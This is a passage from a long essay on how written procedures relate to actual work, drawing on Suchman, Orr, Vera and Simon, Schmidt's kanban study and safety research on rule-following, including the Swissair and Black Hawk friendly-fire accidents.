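Orr found that technicians improvised constantly as they dealt with both the machine and the customer. Their manuals prescribed a series of tests without explaining what the tests were for. The technicians used the manuals, but tried to work out the purpose of each test so they would understand what its result showed about the machine.

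When a manual was wrong, copier technicians relied on one another. In *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, Brand quotes a story that Orr heard a technician tell his colleagues. Older circuit boards burned out when a part called a dicorotron short-circuited. With a new board, the copier instead shut down and displayed error code E053. The manual's list of parts to replace for that code did not include the dicorotron. Occasionally the copier also displayed F066, which did lead to the right part. The technician and a colleague ran the copier for four hours before they saw both codes together.

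The company's service record covered calls taken, calls closed, the time they took and the parts used. It showed this job as a slow call that used one new dicorotron. The most useful thing the technicians learned was that the manual gave bad advice for a common error code, and technicians passed this on by telling the story. A manager who read only the service record might have wondered why two technicians needed four hours to change a part, and would have had no reason to correct the manual.

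Suchman's 1983 paper also warned designers that if a computer system treats office work as a fixed series of steps, staff have to do all the interpreting before they enter anything, and the system helps only with what is left. *Workflow From Within and Without* (Bowers, Button and Sharrock, 1995) describes workflow software that had much the same effect. The study drew on fieldwork at three sites where a large British printing firm ran a government department's print services. The contract required the firm to record its work on the system as it happened, and the department inspected the resulting reports at monthly audit meetings.

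Printers had to identify themselves and the job on a keypad at the start and end of each process. The software rejected any job without a number. It was designed as if each process had one operator and each operator did one thing at a time. Printing went smoothly largely because the staff did not work that way. They started regular jobs before the order had arrived, scanned the next document while a long run was printing, and took over one another's machines at lunch. The operator filling in had to log the work under the absent colleague's name, so the record did not show the colleague's lunch break.

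The firm could not abandon the system without breaking its contract, so each site found a way to work with it. In London, the printers entered their work as they went along and used the software's own workarounds. One of these let them enter several jobs as a group but divided the materials equally among the jobs, so a job printed entirely on white paper could appear to have used 0.09 sheets of blue. By the researchers' last visit, the London staff had worked overtime every week since the contract began. They had cleared their in-trays during the working day only once in six months, after the system had been down for three days.

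The two northern sites did not use the keypads. Printers worked as they always had and wrote the details on the paper docket that travelled with each job. At the end of the day or the next morning, an administrator typed everything into the system. The department still got a report that could justify the bill, but the report was reconstructed afterwards, so it could not show what was happening on the shopfloor at the time. Being able to see work as it happened was one of the software's promised benefits.

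The northern sites departed furthest from the system's intended use and may have kept the better record of the work, although Bowers and colleagues did not check either set of entries against an independent count. A customer may have good reasons to want a detailed account of what it is paying for, so they do not conclude that the department should have done without such a system. They argue that the arrangement could be reasonable if, among other things, the firm foresees the extra work and includes the cost in its bid.

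### The limits of the field studies

These studies show that a complete, orderly record can come from very different ways of working, but not how often it does. Suchman examined one episode in one office and called her treatment "suggestive rather than exhaustive". Orr studied one corporation, which also employed him. Bowers and colleagues visited three sites of one firm during the first year of a contract, when a new system is likely to cause the most trouble. Zimmerman asked two caseworkers whether official records might be systematically falsified, and admitted that their disbelief was little evidence of what staff in general thought.

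The researchers also concentrated on revealing cases, which tend to be those where something went wrong. The tape of K's problem invoice would be the same even if K had processed ninety-nine others that month and all of them had matched at the first attempt. Measuring how often a procedure runs as written would require picking payments at random, following each from order to cheque and comparing what staff did with what they filed, which none of these researchers did.

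The four studies are also not independent. Zimmerman drew on Garfinkel, and Suchman cited Zimmerman. Orr and Suchman were colleagues at PARC, while Button worked at a Xerox laboratory in Cambridge and his paper builds on Suchman's ideas. All four studies used methods that are good at revealing improvisation. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from four groups with different expectations.

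None of these studies compared an office that had a written procedure with one that did not, so they do not show how much the procedure contributed in general. It did contribute a great deal in the accounts payable case, where K and R knew that something was missing because the official sequence specified which documents a paid order should leave behind.

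## The defence of plans in cognitive science and in the study of cooperative work

K and R used the accounts payable procedure as a resource, which is how Suchman describes plans. Other researchers thought plans could do more. In cognitive science, Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon argued that even improvised action depends on stored symbols and rules, and that good plans already allow for surprises. Kjeld Schmidt, who studied how people coordinate their work, argued that some workplace procedures determine what a person does next unless she has good reason to do something else.

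### What Vera and Simon mean by a symbol

In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) replied to Suchman and other writers who they believed were denying that people think by manipulating symbols. Simon was a founder of artificial intelligence and had spent decades building programs that simulate human thought.

A symbol, in their sense, is a pattern that stands for something. A system must be able to compare it with another pattern, judge whether the two are alike, and act differently depending on the result. Someone who sees a cat forms a symbol for the animal, which gives her access to what she remembers about cats. Another symbol, for petting, sets her muscles moving. A symbol need not be a word, and she need not be aware of it. She can also have the cat symbol when there is no cat, since perception can go wrong.

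This definition covers a great deal of action that involves no planning. Vera and Simon describe a driver who follows the rule "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left". Psychologists call this kind of rule, which links a condition to an action, a production. An experienced driver is hardly aware of the steering wheel, and writers on situated action had taken this as a sign that she was simply responding to the road. Vera and Simon reply that being unaware of a symbol doesn't mean it is absent. A learner has to think about the wheel. With practice she attends to the road instead, but what she learned about the wheel is still in her memory.

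The driver's rule is incomplete, because a road can fork. Vera and Simon attribute to Wittgenstein the objection that such a rule would work only if someone specified every state to which it applied. They answer that other rules direct the driver's attention and so determine which branch counts as "the road". They add that Mother Hubbard could see that her cupboard was bare without listing every food that wasn't in it.

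This is a good answer to one reading of Garfinkel's exercise, in which students failed to write down everything a conversation had meant. A person or a program can act successfully without completing the list. But they have to get the extra rules from somewhere, and Vera and Simon accept that a system may do the wrong thing without them. A driver has learned hers over years of driving. If a written procedure lacks them, the person following it has to supply them.

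### A puzzle with and without a plan

Vera and Simon compare two programs for the Tower of Hanoi to show that a symbolic program can act in a situated way. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on one of them, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one.

One program plans by dividing the puzzle into goals. To move three disks from peg A to peg C, it must move the top two to B, then the largest to C, then the other two from B to C. Moving two disks is a smaller version of the same puzzle, so the program divides that up too. It keeps a list of unfinished goals and never needs to check the pegs. If somebody moves a disk halfway through, the program has the same problem as the STRIPS robot whose box a visitor has moved.

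The other program keeps no such list. Before each move it looks for the largest disk that is not yet on C. If it can't move that disk, it looks for the largest disk in the way and tries to move that one to the spare peg instead, continuing until it finds a disk it can move. With three disks, numbered from smallest to largest, it proceeds like this:

| Move | Largest disk not yet on C | What is in the way | What the program does |
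|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Disk 2, with disk 1 on top of it | Moves 1 to C |
| 2 | 3 | Disk 2 | Moves 2 to B |
| 3 | 3 | Disk 1, now on C | Moves 1 to B |
| 4 | 3 | Nothing | Moves 3 to C |
| 5 | 2 | Disk 1 | Moves 1 to A |
| 6 | 2 | Nothing | Moves 2 to C |
| 7 | 1 | Nothing | Moves 1 to C |

If someone rearranges the disks between moves, the program continues from the new arrangement. It meets every criterion for situated action that Vera and Simon could find in the literature, yet it consists entirely of symbols and productions.

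They also report that beginners at the puzzle often work from what they see, as the perceptual program does, but tend to plan moves of whole stacks as they become more skilled. Practice made these people more dependent on plans, which supports the suspicion that Suchman's tapes of first-time copier users show plans at their weakest. The comparison is limited, though, because a remembered plan is safer in a typical experiment, where nobody disturbs the disks, than in an office.

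Working from what is visible also has risks. Jill Larkin, who built a more general perceptual program, observed 100 errors people made while brewing coffee, 70 of which occurred because the equipment hid something important, such as whether the pot was already full.

### Pengi, the program without a plan

Vera and Simon then turned to Pengi, a program offered by its makers as an alternative to planning. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote it in 1987 to play the arcade game Pengo, in which the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. The penguin can kill a bee by kicking a block at it. Each kick also changes the maze, and the game moves too fast for much calculation. Agre and Chapman, who drew on Suchman, described everyday life as "a continual improvisation". Spector's *Situated Activity* quotes them as questioning the whole idea that action comes from executing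 plans.

Pengi has rules such as running away when something is chasing the penguin. It picks out things by their part in what the penguin is doing, such as "the-block-I'm-pushing" or the bee that is chasing it, whereas a STRIPS-style planner would name every bee and record its location. Agre and Chapman called Pengi's representations indexical-functional. They are indexical because what they refer to depends on the occasion, and functional because they pick out whatever matters for the action. If one bee gives up the chase and another takes over, the rule for running away still applies, and the program has no list of bees to correct. When no bee is chasing the penguin, the rule lapses and another applies. The penguin's behaviour looks purposeful although Pengi has no plan for the game.

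Agre and Chapman argued that Pengi does not use symbols in the traditional sense, because its terms are not tied to particular objects. Vera and Simon consider this a misunderstanding. A symbol can stand for any bee that happens to be chasing the penguin, just as their perceptual program has a symbol for whichever disk is the largest not yet on C. If symbols always had to refer to the same object, they point out, "that block" and "she" would not be symbols either. Pengi also keeps track of objects on the screen with markers. These markers are not attached to the ice blocks themselves, so they must be part of the program's internal representation of the game.

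They also doubted that Pengi's approach would work for harder tasks. Pengi needs prewritten rules that cover every possible state of the game. Everything relevant is on the screen, and there is only one penguin to control. They contrasted Pengi with Phoenix, a program that fights simulated forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Its bulldozers have reflexes that move them away from the flames within seconds. But a rendezvous between two bulldozers on the far side of a fire needs a plan, and a coordinator called the Fireboss has to rely on the others' reports because it has no sensors of its own. If the wind changes and a bulldozer flees, the planning part of the program does not detect this until its next routine check, and Phoenix then has to revise the plan.

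Vera and Simon are right, by their own definition, that Pengi uses symbols, but that definition excludes very little. Suchman's copier help system, which matched the machine's state against a stored plan, would also count as using symbols, and it still left users repeating steps without making progress. We therefore can't judge whether a system's plan suits the situation by whether the system uses symbols.

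Vera and Simon write that a system responding only to the features it has categories for will probably ignore a surprising event outside those categories or behave inappropriately. The copier did this when a user put one page in the handler instead of the whole document.

### The canoe in the rapids

The sharpest disagreement over planning concerns an example from Suchman's book. She wrote that someone about to canoe through rapids may well plan a route, but that when it comes to handling the boat "you effectively abandon the plan" and rely on skill. Vera and Simon thought no experienced canoeist would believe this. They argued that anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out, and that experts who do have to abandon it sometimes die.

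Vera and Simon also had a different idea of what a plan is. A chess master may look many moves ahead, but only to choose the next move, and she thinks again once her opponent has replied. Vera and Simon call this kind of plan a strategy, because each action depends on information about the current situation, and they suspect that most human plans are strategies. In their account, the canoeist's plan is a broad path that uses the main currents and avoids the obvious obstacles. She leaves the path to dodge a rock, then makes returning to it her next goal. Most importantly, the plan reduces the number of emergencies in which she has to improvise, which they compare to defensive driving.

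Suchman's example concentrates on what the canoeist does in fast water, but much of the plan's value may lie in reducing how much fast water she has to enter. Procedures can also reduce the number of difficult situations people face. An office that always matches three documents before paying still gets awkward invoices, but it probably has fewer disputes about whether it has paid.

The two sides were closer than the exchange suggests. Vera and Simon understood Suchman to say that plans and actions had no causal relation, but they concede in a footnote that she allows, on the same page as the canoe example, that a plan may determine the conditions from which the action starts. Elsewhere in the book she says that plans position people to exploit some circumstances and avoid others, as a broad path through the rapids does. Suchman had not denied that people plan, and Vera and Simon did not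 think that a canoeist carries out a list of paddle strokes. Since Suchman was arguing that plans are resources, "abandon" was a poor choice of word.

Vera and Simon still disagree with Suchman about what happens after the canoeist dodges the rock. They hold that the plan remains in force and brings her back to her path. If plans are maps, as Suchman holds, the plan cannot explain how the canoeist recognises the path from an unexpected position in moving water. Vera and Simon would say that she has further rules for this. Someone watching from the bank could not tell which account was right, because in both the canoeist returns to the path if she can.

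### The replies

Suchman, Agre and William Clancey, a researcher at the Institute for Research on Learning, replied in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*. In *The Symbolic Worldview* (1993), Agre treated the dispute as a clash of worldviews. In a later account of his years in artificial intelligence, he wrote that no matter how scholarly a criticism of the field was, its members would respond that the critic had misunderstood some basic point.

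*Situated Action* (Clancey, 1993), the longest of the three replies, denies that Clancey or his allies ever claimed that symbolic models cannot help us understand people. Such models describe patterns in behaviour, and in a stable environment they can control a useful robot. Clancey objects to treating the model as the mechanism behind the behaviour. He writes that "We can model anything symbolically", so a successful model does not settle what people can do that the program cannot.

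Clancey calls the underlying mistake a category error. A recipe or a diagram is a representation that somebody makes, looks at and interprets. A structure in the brain is not a representation in that sense, because the person never looks at it. Vera and Simon had cited DNA as an example of symbols without consciousness. Clancey replies that DNA is a code for the biologist who studies it, but the organism doesn't interpret it. He also complains that their definition groups vending machines with cats and people, so it is little help to anyone trying to build a better robot.

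Clancey proposed that the brain, instead of storing symbols, forms new groupings of neurons during each activity, so that perceiving and moving develop together. He drew this idea largely from the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman and presented it as a highly simplified set of hypotheses. He also warned that Suchman might find his version of situated action uninteresting or incomprehensible.

Vera and Simon published rejoinders to their critics in the same issue. They had already partly answered Clancey in their original article, where they say that nobody knows what form symbols take in the brain, that the activation of a neuron could serve as one, and that for events lasting a few milliseconds it may be better to talk about neurons than symbols. So they were not committed to anything like written sentences in the head. But allowing symbols to take more forms strengthens Clancey's complaint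 that the word explains little.

The remaining scientific disagreement is about whether the brain stores structures and retrieves them or forms them afresh during each activity. The rest of the dispute is mostly about emphasis. Donald Norman, who introduced the journal issue, predicted this in a passage that LibreTexts' *Symbols and Situations* reproduces. He wrote that supporters of a new approach stress the old one's flaws, while defenders of the old one play down its difficulties and doubt that the new one is new. Vera and Simon did conclude that situated action was not a new approach to cognition.

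Suchman's argument about procedures does not depend on whether people think in symbols, because a written prescription could be incomplete either way. Vera and Simon's examples also leave out the difficulty that whoever writes an organisation's procedure is usually not there when people follow it. The canoeist planned the route herself, and because she is in the boat she can revise the plan when she sees the water.

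### Maps and scripts

Schmidt (1999), in *Of maps and scripts*, considered the case where a plan's author is absent. He worked in computer-supported cooperative work, a field that studies how people work together and designs software to help them. Many designers in the field had concluded from Suchman's research that software should not try to regulate people's work. They built shared electronic spaces where colleagues could talk and point at things, and left other companies to develop software that routes work from one person to the next. Schmidt thought these designers had drawn too broad a conclusion from too little evidence. He acknowledged that he owed much to Suchman and said he wanted to find the proper limits of her approach, not to reject it.

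Schmidt's first complaint is about how researchers read procedures. A procedure read as a complete description of the work will always turn out to be false, but the staff may never have read it that way. His example is Louis Bucciarelli, who spent years studying engineers at a firm that made solar panels. Bucciarelli wrote that the firm's milestone charts gave an illusion of definiteness, because they showed every task with a clear beginning and end. Schmidt asks whom the charts had misled, since Bucciarelli had no evidence that any engineer believed the tasks were so tidy, or that anyone had got into trouble for treating the dates loosely. The contradiction between the charts and the engineers' practice may have existed only for Bucciarelli.

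Schmidt then returns to K and R's missing page. Suchman had concluded that the staff's orderly work produces the procedural structure of office work, and that this structure does not reflect some lasting structure behind it. Agre, reviewing her book, took the accounting study to show that procedures did not specify how the work should proceed. Schmidt replies that the case shows two people recovering from a breakdown. The payment procedure was not written for orders whose records had disappeared, so the case cannot show how the procedure works when all three documents are available. He disputes the general conclusion that Suchman and her readers drew from the episode, but not her account of it.

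Small groups can be equally misleading. Foss Electric, a Danish manufacturer, set out to build the S4000, an instrument for testing raw milk. Its programmers had previously worked alone or in pairs, but this time eleven of them were writing about 200,000 lines of code together. They shared offices and held the usual meetings, but still felt they didn't know what state the project was in, and at the worst point they almost abandoned their goals for the software.

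They got out of the crisis by introducing a form. Anyone who found a bug filled one in with a description and a first diagnosis. Three designers then decided which part of the software was probably at fault, rated the severity and set a date for the correction. The form went to the programmer responsible for that part, who fixed the bug and reported to the colleague who was putting the parts together. Copies went into a binder that everybody could consult, so about twenty testers and designers could now see who was supposed to be doing what.

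The programmers chose this procedure themselves because talking to one another was no longer enough, so it is hard to dismiss as a manager's unrealistic idea of the work. But the case has no comparison group, and people who have just come through a crisis may give the form more credit than it deserves.

Suchman had compared plans to maps, and Schmidt agrees that the procedure served K and R as a map. Other procedures, he argues, are more like scripts. A pilot's checklist lists the safety-critical tasks for each stage of a flight, such as engine start or landing, in order, so the pilot does not have to decide which tasks matter or which to do first. According to Schmidt, its designers deliberately reduced the pilot's local control. The checklist is weaker evidence than the bug form, because he describes its purpose but does not report how crews use it.

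### A factory that ran on cards

His main example comes from a factory he calls Repro Equipment, which used cards to coordinate the production of cabinets. The system is known as kanban, the Japanese word for a card. Each container of parts has one card, which gives the part number and batch size. When a worker has used up the parts, the card goes back to the colleague who makes them and serves as an order for another batch. Nobody may make a part without a card, and workers must use standard containers filled with the prescribed quantity. If a part has four cards and each container holds 50, for example, the factory should never have more than 200 of that part waiting for use.

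Whoever sets up the system decides how many containers each part needs and how large the batches should be, taking into account how long each machine needs to change over and which parts compete for it. The worker who receives a card doesn't have to know any of this. Schmidt reports that workers normally made the batch without looking for reasons not to. Each worker would have wasted effort by reconsidering the whole factory's priorities at every card. A card therefore determined what a worker did far more closely than a map determines a traveller's route.

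Kanban can handle only small changes in demand, though, and at Repro demand fluctuated widely. If the factory used up a part needed only for a rare model, its card automatically triggered an order for more, even if nobody would need the part for months. The new batch could occupy a machine needed for something urgent. A forklift driver who had heard about a rush order from the order office would sometimes put such a card in his back pocket, or leave it on the truck for a while. Other workers ordered parts before a container was empty or changed the size of a batch.

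These workers were breaking the written rules, but the managers were delighted when they found out. The chief executive said that without "these guys" the company would have gone bust long ago. Schmidt emphasises that the workers never switched the system off. The driver held back one card and later returned it to circulation, after which the normal arrangement resumed. Schmidt describes this as a temporary change to the script's settings.

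He concludes that a script has authority without causing anyone's behaviour. It offers a limited choice of steps that are safe, legal or efficient, and people rely on it unless they have good reasons not to. They judge for themselves whether they have such a reason, but they don't do so at every step.

Someone who agrees with Suchman can accept most of this. Schmidt says that no procedure describes an action completely, that situations beyond any procedure's limits will eventually arise, and that procedures do not operate like computer algorithms. He disagrees with her claim that plans serve only to orient people. The cards are good evidence against that claim, since one clear exception is enough to refute a general claim. They don't show how common such scripts are, and Schmidt doesn't say how many cards the workers followed and how many they held back.

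The forklift driver also relied on somebody in the order office telling him about the rush order, which was not on any card. Without that conversation, he would presumably have delivered the card and tied up the machine. The script worked as well as it did partly because people exchanged information that the system did not carry.

### The physical form of a procedure

Schmidt also thought researchers had neglected the objects on which people write procedures. A printed checklist looks the same whatever the pilot has done, so he has to keep track of his place. Boxes to tick, or a window that slides down the list, make this easier. A bug form, by contrast, changes as it moves through the organisation. When it arrives on a programmer's desk, he knows this bug is his to fix, and the notes on it show what his colleagues have already decided.

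This helps to explain why some procedures act as scripts. A busy person may not notice that a general rule in a binder applies to her now, whereas a kanban card gives a particular worker a particular job. But such an object can direct her attention only to what its designer provided for. The London printers' keypads also prompted a clear next step, but that step did not match the way the printers shared out the work.

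### Winograd, Suchman and The Coordinator

A script needs categories that its users share, and in 1994 Suchman and the computer scientist Terry Winograd debated who should choose them. Winograd was an unlikely opponent, since Vera and Simon had treated his 1986 book with Fernando Flores as one of the first statements of the situated view. In it, Winograd and Flores warn that describing a manager's situation as a set of alternatives imposes an observer's understanding on it, and that writing a computer program forces the programmer to do this in advance.

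Winograd and Flores also helped develop The Coordinator, an electronic mail program that required users to label their messages by type, such as a request or an offer. The recipient then had a set of responses, such as promising to do the job, declining or making a counter-offer. The program could use these labels to keep track of who had committed to what.

Suchman argued that the labels were a form of discipline, because users had to fit what they wanted to say into categories that somebody else had chosen, and the resulting record exposed their commitments to the organisation's scrutiny. Winograd replied that large organisations need shared categories so that people who do not know one another can coordinate their work. In *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) explained that she had started from the premise that people who design such systems also design organisational life.

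The value of labelling a message depends on how much the people already know about each other's situation. Gumperz's secretary, who wanted a break, asked whether a colleague would be around for the next ten minutes. With The Coordinator, she would have had to label this as a question or a request. Her colleague understood her without a label, and the polite vagueness made it easy to say no. If the two had worked in different countries and never met, the vagueness might have left her waiting all afternoon for her break.

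Foss Electric supports Winograd's view that categories are needed, since pairs of programmers had managed without a bug form and a team of eleven had not. It also gives some support to Suchman's concern about who chooses them. The people who rated bugs and received the forms had designed the scheme themselves to solve a problem they shared. The printers worked around their software, which came with a customer's contract. The two workplaces differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much of this was due to the choice of categories, but it suggests that a writer should find out whether the categories make sense to the people who will apply them before treating deviations as disobedience.

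### When a procedure can carry a decision

A procedure carries a decision if the person following it can take the next step without working out again whether it is the right one. Schmidt's cases and Suchman's together suggest four conditions:

1. The writer was able to work out in advance which cases would arise and how the steps depend on one another.
2. The person following the procedure can tell whether the case in front of her is one of those cases.
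3. The people who use the procedure agree on what its terms mean, and they are answerable for following it.
4. If a case falls outside the procedure, someone who knows this can change or suspend the instruction before it does harm.

Schmidt states the first and third conditions more or less directly, and the card system illustrates the fourth. The second comes more from the photocopier case, where a user on a garden path had no sign that her job didn't fit the assumptions behind the instruction to press Start. K and R could see that their case was an exception, so they stopped treating the procedure as a script and used it as a map.

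The same written rule can therefore be enough to settle one decision but not another. Suppose a developer's rule says to withhold any AI system that scores above a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities. When a system scores above that level, the person reading the score does not need to deliberate about what to do. A low score is enough to settle the decision to release only if the test covered the situations that matter, and the reader cannot tell from the score alone whether it missed some.

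The fourth condition can also conflict with a procedure's purpose, because making a rule easier to suspend helps people who are mistaken as much as those who have noticed something its author missed. The forklift driver was right to pocket the card, but a driver who wanted less work could have done the same. Designers of flight checklists limit the pilot's discretion because a tired or hurried pilot may feel sure that a step is unnecessary.

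## What safety research says about following and departing from rules

Safety researchers disagree about whether an organisation should try to prevent departures from its procedures or help people to make them well.

In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys (2013) reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two models in it. In the top-down model, experts write rules that set fixed, comprehensive limits on what workers may do, and managers treat departures as violations to suppress. In the bottom-up model, rules are local and changeable, workers are also experts, and much of their competence lies in adapting rules to circumstances.

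Ten years earlier, Dekker (2003) had described a similar pair of models in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*. His idea that procedures are resources for action comes from Suchman, so the paper extends her argument to safety rather than testing it independently.

### The case for following the rule

The people who write a rule often know things that the person following it cannot. An airline can study hundreds of incidents, while a pilot may never smell smoke in the cockpit in her whole career. If she does, she has minutes to think about a problem that the rule writers could consider for months.

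Accident statistics seem to support the top-down model as well. One study for an aircraft manufacturer named pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker objects that such studies look only at accidents, and that just as many deviations may end safely. If pilots deviated in some way on 80 per cent of all flights, about 80 per cent of accident flights would include a deviation even if deviating were harmless. Investigators who call a deviation a primary factor are claiming that it helped cause the accident, but they make this judgement knowing that the aircraft crashed.

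Mascini argues that knowing how an action turned out makes it hard to judge fairly who was to blame. He avoided this problem by asking the staff of a coke factory why they broke rules, instead of starting from a disaster. Their reasons made him doubt the common assumptions that safety rules are good and that people who break them are in the wrong. One weakness of his evidence is that people have good reason to make their own rule-breaking sound sensible.

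Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers a better defence of the top-down model, one that doesn't depend on counting violations. In *Safety III* (2026), she disputes the claim that traditional safety management mostly reacts to accidents, arguing that every industry has always put its main emphasis on preventing them. She points out that hospitals do not wait for a crisis before they introduce infection control or protocols for giving drugs.

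*Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) argues that engineers can rule out whole classes of accident by analysing the hazards, without foreseeing every accident. Its simplest example is a pair of connectors shaped so that a technician cannot join the wrong wires, whatever confusion led him to try. This is a good reply to the argument that no instruction can cover every situation. But it works best for hazards that designers can remove from the equipment, because someone still has to recognise when a written rule applies.

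### The case for adapting the rule

Supporters of the bottom-up model start from the difference between work-as-imagined (work as rule-writers describe it) and work-as-done (work as people carry it out). Some of the clearest evidence that the two differ comes from labour disputes. Workers who want to put pressure on an employer without striking sometimes follow every rule exactly, and then cannot get the job done. So the employer must normally rely on workers departing from its rules. This doesn't show that the departures are safe, because the employer may be gaining speed from them.

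Dekker's main example is the mechanics who service aircraft between flights. They may have half an hour to prepare an aircraft with many faults, far from base and without the right parts or tools. They get the work done by improvising, and they pass on what they learn in unofficial notes. Their supervisors believe that the aircraft are safe because the mechanics follow procedures. Supervisors therefore take a mechanic's signature to mean that he followed the applicable procedures, while to the mechanic it means that he finished the job despite the obstacles. As with the payment files that Suchman's clerks assembled, a reader can't tell from the signed form whether the procedures were followed.

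Even a short, fixed checklist leaves some judgement to the person using it. Before landing, airline pilots use one to check that the wheels are down and the flaps are set. Dekker says a computer could do most of this, yet no airliner had fully automated the checklist when he wrote. He explains that landings differ in timing, workload and priorities, so the crew has to fit the checks around their other work.

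He also cites research on US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews had brought heavier and more capable aircraft into service without a manual for fitting them into existing routines. The researchers found that crews wrote down little of the process and that practice varied from ship to ship, but the carriers had a remarkable safety record. Dangerous work can therefore be safe without detailed written procedures, though the lack of procedures may not be why the carriers were safe. Their crews also had constant practice and could learn directly from one another.

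In their companion paper, Hale and Borys draw on both models to propose a framework for managing rules, centred on monitoring and adapting them. A manager who finds that staff regularly skip a step would have to find out why before deciding whether to enforce it, change it or drop it. She would simply enforce the step if she followed only the top-down model, while with only the bottom-up model she might let staff keep skipping it and never learn whether it mattered to someone in another department.

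Rules also differ in how much they leave open. Hale and Swuste (1998), in *Safety Rules*, distinguish rules that set a goal, rules that specify an action, and rules that specify how to reach a decision. "Keep the patient free of infection" sets a goal, "give the antibiotic within an hour before the incision" specifies an action, and a rule about whom to consult before skipping the antibiotic specifies how to reach a decision. An organisation can therefore be strict about how people depart from a rule without forbidding departures.

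### Dekker's double bind

Dekker argues that when a worker faces a surprise, an organisation may blame her either for sticking to a procedure that doesn't work or for departing from it unsuccessfully. He calls this a double bind.

| | The rule suits the situation | The rule does not suit the situation |
|---|---|---|
| **She follows the rule** | The work is probably safe | She fails to adapt, and others blame her for being inflexible |
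| **She adapts the rule** | Her adaptation may fail, and others blame her for breaking the rule | Her adaptation may work, but if it fails, others blame her for breaking the rule |

She has to choose before she knows which column she is in, whereas the people who judge her usually know how things turned out.

Dekker illustrates the dilemma with the 1998 crash of a Swissair airliner near Halifax, Nova Scotia. The pilots noticed a burning smell and then smoke. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and proposed dumping fuel early to reach a safe landing weight. The captain told him not to descend too fast and insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire. The fire spread, the pilots lost control, and all 229 people on board died.

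The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, whose report came out after Dekker had finished his paper, found that from the moment the pilots first noticed the smell, they didn't have enough time to land at Halifax before the fire made a safe landing impossible. The crash therefore isn't evidence that departing from the procedure would have saved anyone. It is still a good example of the bind, since neither pilot could know how bad the fire was.

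People who expect punishment for breaking a rule will wait for stronger evidence that it doesn't fit, and in an emergency they may not have time to wait. But encouraging people to use their own judgement means they will also adapt rules they should have followed. Dekker concludes that organisations should study the gap between procedure and practice and train people to judge when and how to adapt. One of his examples is "controlled shedding", in which an airline could decide which tasks pilots should drop first when they have too much to do, and train them to do so. This would in effect be another rule, for when pilots cannot follow all the others. Dekker admits that researchers still knew little about how to train such judgement in general.

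His remedy also focuses on the person making the adaptation, though much depends on whether other people understand it. Dekker says the firefighters who died in the 1949 Mann Gulch fire in Montana were the ones who stuck to a rule about carrying their tools everywhere. In Karl Weick's account, which Dekker cites, the foreman improvised by burning a patch of grass in front of him and lying down in the ashes while the main fire passed over. This saved his life, but his crew couldn't see the point of lighting another fire and ran on.

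### Two helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. The fighters and helicopters belonged to the same operation, which protected Kurdish refugees and enforced a no-fly zone against Iraqi aircraft. The weather was clear, and the crew of an AWACS radar plane was responsible for tracking and controlling the operation's aircraft.

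In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model of Accidents*, Leveson, Allen and Storey describe how the fighters entered the zone about an hour after the helicopters.

The lead pilot detected a low, slow contact and queried it electronically, but it did not return the code that friendly aircraft in the zone were supposed to transmit. He reported it to the AWACS, where a controller told him there was nothing on radar there. When he reported it again, a controller said there were now radar returns at that location but did not say they might be friendly.

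The fighters then flew past for a closer look, but probably too fast and too far away for the pilots to see the helicopters' markings. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks mounted on small wings, which made them look like the Russian-built Hind helicopters that Iraq flew, and the pilots had not seen a Black Hawk with these tanks in any training picture. The lead pilot identified two Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "tally two", which he later said meant only that he could see two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as confirmation, and each pilot fired a missile.

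Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, explains the accident by what he calls practical drift. Snook, in *Friendly Fire*, defines it as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, summarises his model in four stages:

1. Planners write procedures for the worst case, in which units depend closely on one another.
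2. Units follow these procedures on ordinary days, when they depend on one another much less and many of the steps seem unnecessary.
3. Each unit adapts its procedures to its own work. The adapted version is efficient, and every day without an accident makes it more of a routine.
4. An unusual event makes the units depend closely on one another again. Each assumes that the others are following the written procedure, although it no longer follows that procedure itself.

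Several arrangements in northern Iraq had been reasonable for the people who used them.

| Original rule or usual practice | What happened with helicopters | Local reason | Effect on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friendly aircraft enters the zone until fighters have searched it | The helicopters had an official exception | They flew often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone | Nobody had told the fighter pilots about the exception |
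| Aircraft change radio frequency on entering the zone | The helicopters stayed on the frequency they used on the way there | They lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios, and the commander had heard the practice described as a safety measure | They could not hear the fighters |
| One AWACS controller hands aircraft over to another at the boundary | The first controller kept the helicopters | They usually stayed near the boundary for a short time | The controller responsible for the zone did not know they were deep inside it |

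The AWACS crew also had a reason for removing the helicopters' symbol from their screens. The radar had lost the helicopters when they flew behind mountains, and commanders on the ground were watching the same display. According to the officer in charge of the controllers, the crew did not want to show the commanders a position that might be wrong. But removing the symbol also removed the crew's own reminder that friendly helicopters were in the zone.

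Even a good adaptation helped to hide the problem. The head of an F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to get the helicopters' flight schedules, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet the helicopters. The operation's commander flew with that squadron, saw the schedules at its briefings and assumed that every squadron received them. He had the power to fix the problem for everyone, but he didn't know that the F-15 squadron wasn't getting the schedules.

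The contrast between work-as-imagined and work-as-done is usually between how rule-writers picture the work and how workers do it. In Iraq, the workers also had mistaken ideas about one another's work. The fighter pilots assumed there were no friendly aircraft in the zone, as the written order required, and the AWACS controllers assumed the helicopters stayed near the boundary. Each group knew its own work well, but could not use that knowledge to correct its assumptions about the others.

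### How much drift explains

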